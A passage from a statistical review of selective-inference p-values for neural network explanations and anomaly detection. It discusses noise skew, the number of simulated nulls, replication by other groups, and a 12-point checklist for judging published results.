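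The results of Miwa and colleagues and Katsuoka and colleagues look better, but their simulations would probably have missed a small excess of false positives. If the true error rate were 6%, a simulation with 1,000 nulls would give a rate outside the range compatible with 5% only about a third of the time, compared with 99% of the time for 10,000 nulls. Neither group tested the 0.01 level, where heavy tails distort the error rate most.

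The VAE test may still be more robust to skewed noise. Its detector marks pixels that are brighter or darker than their reconstruction, so the heavy tail on one side may be partly offset by the light tail on the other. The classifier in the attention experiments learned to detect bright areas, so the heavy upper tail matters more there. Running both tests on 10,000 nulls at the same levels would show whether they differ.

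Averaging also helps, since the average of 25 independent pixels is much closer to Gaussian than a single pixel. But the selective p-value often depends on the far tail of that average's distribution, where the Gaussian approximation is least accurate. Real noise may also be less Gaussian than the noise in these simulations. In magnitude images from MRI scanners, for example, the noise is close to Gaussian in bright tissue but skewed in dark areas. An analyst should therefore first compare the real noise with a Gaussian, then simulate noise with the distribution they find.

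### Real images labelled normal

Real normal images can serve as true nulls for a conformal test if they are exchangeable with the held-out normal images. For a test of equal brightness, they are more useful as a source of realistic noise, because even healthy tissue can violate the null hypothesis.

Two scans of the same person, taken in quick succession and carefully aligned, have the same true image. Subtracting one from the other leaves only noise, with twice the variance of a single scan's noise. The analyst can divide this difference by √2, add it to a flat or smoothed image, and run the test on the result. The noise then has a realistic correlation between pixels, and the null hypothesis is true by construction. However, subtraction makes skewed noise symmetric, so this method can't reveal the skew that caused the attention test to fail. Scanning an object of known, uniform brightness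 avoids this problem, although noise in a patient may behave differently.

A rejection rate near 5% on real normal images is still mildly reassuring, because a severe error would often push it far from 5%. How reassuring it is depends on the number of images. Katsuoka and colleagues estimate their error rate from 50 normal photographs in each of four MVTec AD categories. With 50 images, a calibrated test could easily reject between zero and six (0% to 12%). A test with a true error rate of 10% would fall outside this range only about 23% of the time.

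The reference image in this experiment is the average of the training images, which has far less noise than a single photograph. The test's formula uses the same noise level for the reference and the tested image. If the code does too, its standard deviation is up to √2 times too large. For a region fixed in advance, an error that size would reduce the type I error rate from 5% to about 0.6%. It could also offset excess rejections caused by real differences between normal products, so the resulting rejection rate might look well calibrated.

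### Replication by other groups

None of the work discussed here is a replication by a group unconnected to Takeuchi and Duy. The time-series extension by Shiraishi and colleagues has the same six authors as the original attention test, plus one more. Duy developed the Deep SVDD test with two new coauthors, but it is a new method, so its results do not replicate the earlier ones.

The statistical principle has broader support. Neufeld and colleagues, who are outside this group, found the expected coverage when conditioning on simpler selections. The part specific to networks needs independent confirmation, especially the numerical search for transformers and the behaviour of the tests on real noise.

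The code for the attention, diffusion and saliency tests is public, so another group could fairly easily start by rerunning the simulations with new random seeds and reporting exact error rates instead of plots. A separately written program would be a stronger check, because rerunning the original code would also reproduce its mistakes.

### A checklist for a published p-value

1. What exactly is the null hypothesis? A difference in brightness does not establish disease, and it does not establish that the network used the region.
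2. Did the tested input help to train the model, set the threshold, estimate the noise or form the reference? If so, the test has to account for it.
3. Where does the noise covariance come from? Look for separate data, enough examples, and correlation in every direction in which neighbouring values are related.
4. Who chose the threshold, layer, head, model and preprocessing, and when? Any choice made after looking at the tested data belongs in the correction.
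5. How accurate is the truncation region? A finer search should give nearly the same p-value, particularly for a transformer or a borderline result.
6. Do the simulated nulls resemble the application? They should use the same network, input size and preprocessing, with similar noise.
7. How many nulls are there? With 1,000, an observed rate of 6% at the 0.05 level is unremarkable. With 10,000, it is clear evidence of a problem.
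8. Does the paper report error rates at strict levels? Good control at 0.05 says little about a p-value of 0.0001.
9. Does the naive test fail on the same nulls? If it passes, the simulation hardly tests the correction.
10. Does the evidence from normal images use true nulls? A few healthy scans with large p-values cannot establish an error rate.
11. How many inputs, regions and settings did the researchers test? One small p-value out of a hundred is expected by chance.
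12. Has anyone outside the original team reproduced the error rates, preferably with their own code?
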